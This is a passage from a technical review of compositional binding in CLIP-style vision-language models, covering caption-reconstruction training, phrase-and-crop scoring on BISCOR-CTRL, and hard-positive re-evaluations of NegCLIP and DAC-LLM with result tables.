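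Reconstruction added about 3 points on WhatsUp, which tests spatial relations, and on CREPE, which tests composition more broadly. These were its largest gains, as one would expect if the text encoder had been losing relations between words. But its average gain was only 1.7 points, while the altered captions had already added about 5. Ordinary contrastive fine-tuning on the same amount of COCO data, without altered captions, gave 57.0%.

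Giving reconstruction more weight made matching worse. With the alignment loss in place, the average was 63.8% without reconstruction and 64.1% with α = 0.1, but it fell to 62.7% with α = 1 and 61.8% with α = 2. The size of the decoder made little difference, with averages between 63.4% and 64.1% from the smallest T5 to the largest. If more recoverable embeddings always matched better, one would not expect such a decline at higher weights. (Kwon and colleagues didn't measure exact match, so the results don't show how much recoverability actually rose.)

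Training the text encoder so that the frozen T5 could reproduce the original caption, rather than a different one, also hurt performance, even though this objective is closest to what the recovery probe measures. Accuracy fell during training on a test that compares captions with each other, and the embeddings of paraphrases moved apart as the encoder learned to preserve exact wording.

The goals of exact caption recovery and image matching conflict. Exact recovery requires clearly different embeddings for "a sofa by a window" and "a couch near a window". For matching, both embeddings should be close to that of the same photograph, so an ideal caption embedding for this purpose would discard much of the wording.

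*Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) describes a related effect in CLIP's ordinary training. With larger text encoders, the caption embeddings spread out more evenly and used more dimensions, but aligned less well with the image embeddings. The paper suggests that larger encoders retain quirks of phrasing and noise from web captions. The researchers inferred this extra detail from the geometry of the embeddings and did not decode it, but their interpretation fits READ-CLIP's results with heavier weighting.

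### Blaming the single similarity score

Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models*, argue that the main bottleneck is the comparison, which reduces an image and a caption to one global similarity. They built a test, BISCOR-CTRL, from computer-generated scenes in the style of CLEVR. Each example has two nearly identical images and two captions with the same words, and the model must choose the right caption for each image and the right image for each caption. CLIP ViT-B/32 got all four choices right in 1.4% of examples.

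They then kept CLIP frozen and changed only the comparison. Their method cuts the image into many overlapping crops and the caption into phrases. "A black cat and a white dog" becomes "black cat", "white dog" and the full caption. CLIP embeds every crop and phrase separately. If cᵢ is the vector of crop i and pⱼ the vector of phrase j, the new score is

$$
s=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\max_i\;c_i\cdot p_j
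$$

so each of the M phrases counts at its best-fitting crop. The average group score rose from 1.4 to 24.9. About four fifths of the gain came from colours, where the score went from 1.5 to 76.5. Material rose to 15.7 and size to 4.7, while quantity fell slightly, from 3.3 to 2.5.

The experiment shows that CLIP can recognise a black cat when the phrase and the crop contain nothing else, but not that the embedding of the full caption records which colour belongs to which object. The new method hardly needs it to, because the text encoder no longer has to fit two coloured objects into one vector. The improvement could come from avoiding a weak comparison, a crowded caption embedding, or both.

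A second experiment comes closer to separating these. Miranda and colleagues trained a small transformer to judge whether an image and a caption match, and varied what it received from the frozen encoders. All of these models learned from COCO or from a version of COCO with added wrong captions and images:

| Method, starting from CLIP ViT-B/32 | Best group score on BISCOR-CTRL |
|---|---|
| Unchanged CLIP | 1.4 |
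| Fine-tuning both encoders | 1.9 |
| Transformer on the two global vectors | 1.2 |
| Transformer on vectors for image patches and caption tokens | 15.1 |

A more flexible comparison of the two global vectors did not help, which seems to contradict LABCLIP, where a matrix alone was enough. The most likely reason is that LABCLIP was trained and tested on similar CLEVR scenes, whereas this transformer was trained on photographs and tested on artificial scenes. If CLIP stores each coloured object more or less separately, as Uselis and colleagues argue, what a model learns from CLIP's vectors about one set of objects would not carry over to another.

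The two studies suggest that global vectors contain binding information for familiar objects, but not in a form that transfers easily. They don't rule out binding with a single dot product, since Uselis and colleagues trained encoders that could bind unfamiliar objects using cosine scoring alone.

Other recent work has moved in the same direction as Miranda and colleagues. *BindCLIP* (2026) starts from the view that each embedding preserves binding but that comparing the image and text embeddings loses it, so it matches caption tokens with image patches instead. In *Flow-CLIP*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report that adding evidence from tokens and patches improves binding over both CLIP and a learned global alignment. With these methods, an operator can no longer store one vector per image and find matches with a nearest-neighbour search alone, which was part of what made CLIP practical.

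### How much hard negatives really helped

NegCLIP is the best example of recoverability and matching improving together. Fine-tuning with swapped captions, known as hard negatives, more than doubled exact match and raised scores on several matching benchmarks. Kamath, who led the recovery-probe study, later led a critique of such gains, *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024). The paper argues that the benchmarks overstated the gains because every edited caption in those tests was wrong.

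A model can do well on such a test by learning to reject edited captions without learning which edits change the meaning. The researchers therefore added hard positives, which are captions with small edits that keep the meaning. In one set they replaced a word, turning "black table" into "ebony table". In the other they changed the order, turning "the black cat and the carpeted floor" into "the carpeted floor and the black cat". A model now had to score both the original and the reworded caption above the wrong one.

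| Model | Replaced word, old test (%) | Replaced word, new test (%) | Changed order, old test (%) | Changed order, new test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 61.6 | 46.8 | 60.5 | 49.6 |
| NegCLIP | 68.6 | 52.1 | 70.9 | 56.7 |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6 | 48.9 | 72.0 | 61.1 |
| Random scores | 50.0 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 33.3 |

DAC-LLM is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on captions from a language model and on captions altered to be wrong. Its accuracy on replaced words fell by 38.7 points, the largest drop in the study, and its lead over CLIP shrank from 26 points to 2. On average, it scored the harmless rewordings lower than the wrong captions.

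The drops look somewhat worse than they are because the new test is harder for any model. Random scoring loses 16.7 points, about as much as NegCLIP lost on replaced words. NegCLIP's lead over CLIP is a better measure, and most of it remained. It fell from 7.0 to 5.3 points on replaced words and from 10.4 to 7.1 on changed order. Training on both kinds of edit gave a better balance than training on hard negatives alone, and raised accuracy on the new test from 55.7% to 58.0% for replaced words.

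ControlledImCaps avoids the problem in another way. Each caption is correct for one of the photographs, so a model gains nothing by rejecting unusual captions. NegCLIP still improved on the CLIP model it started from. For verbs with two objects, its text score rose from 59 to 87, and exact match on similar captions rose from 6.6% to 39.4%. Fine-tuning also changed the image encoder, so the better caption embeddings may explain only part of the gain in text score. For left and right with two objects, exact match rose from 0.6% to 15.0%, but the text score rose only from 10 to 13 and the image score fell from 4 to 3.
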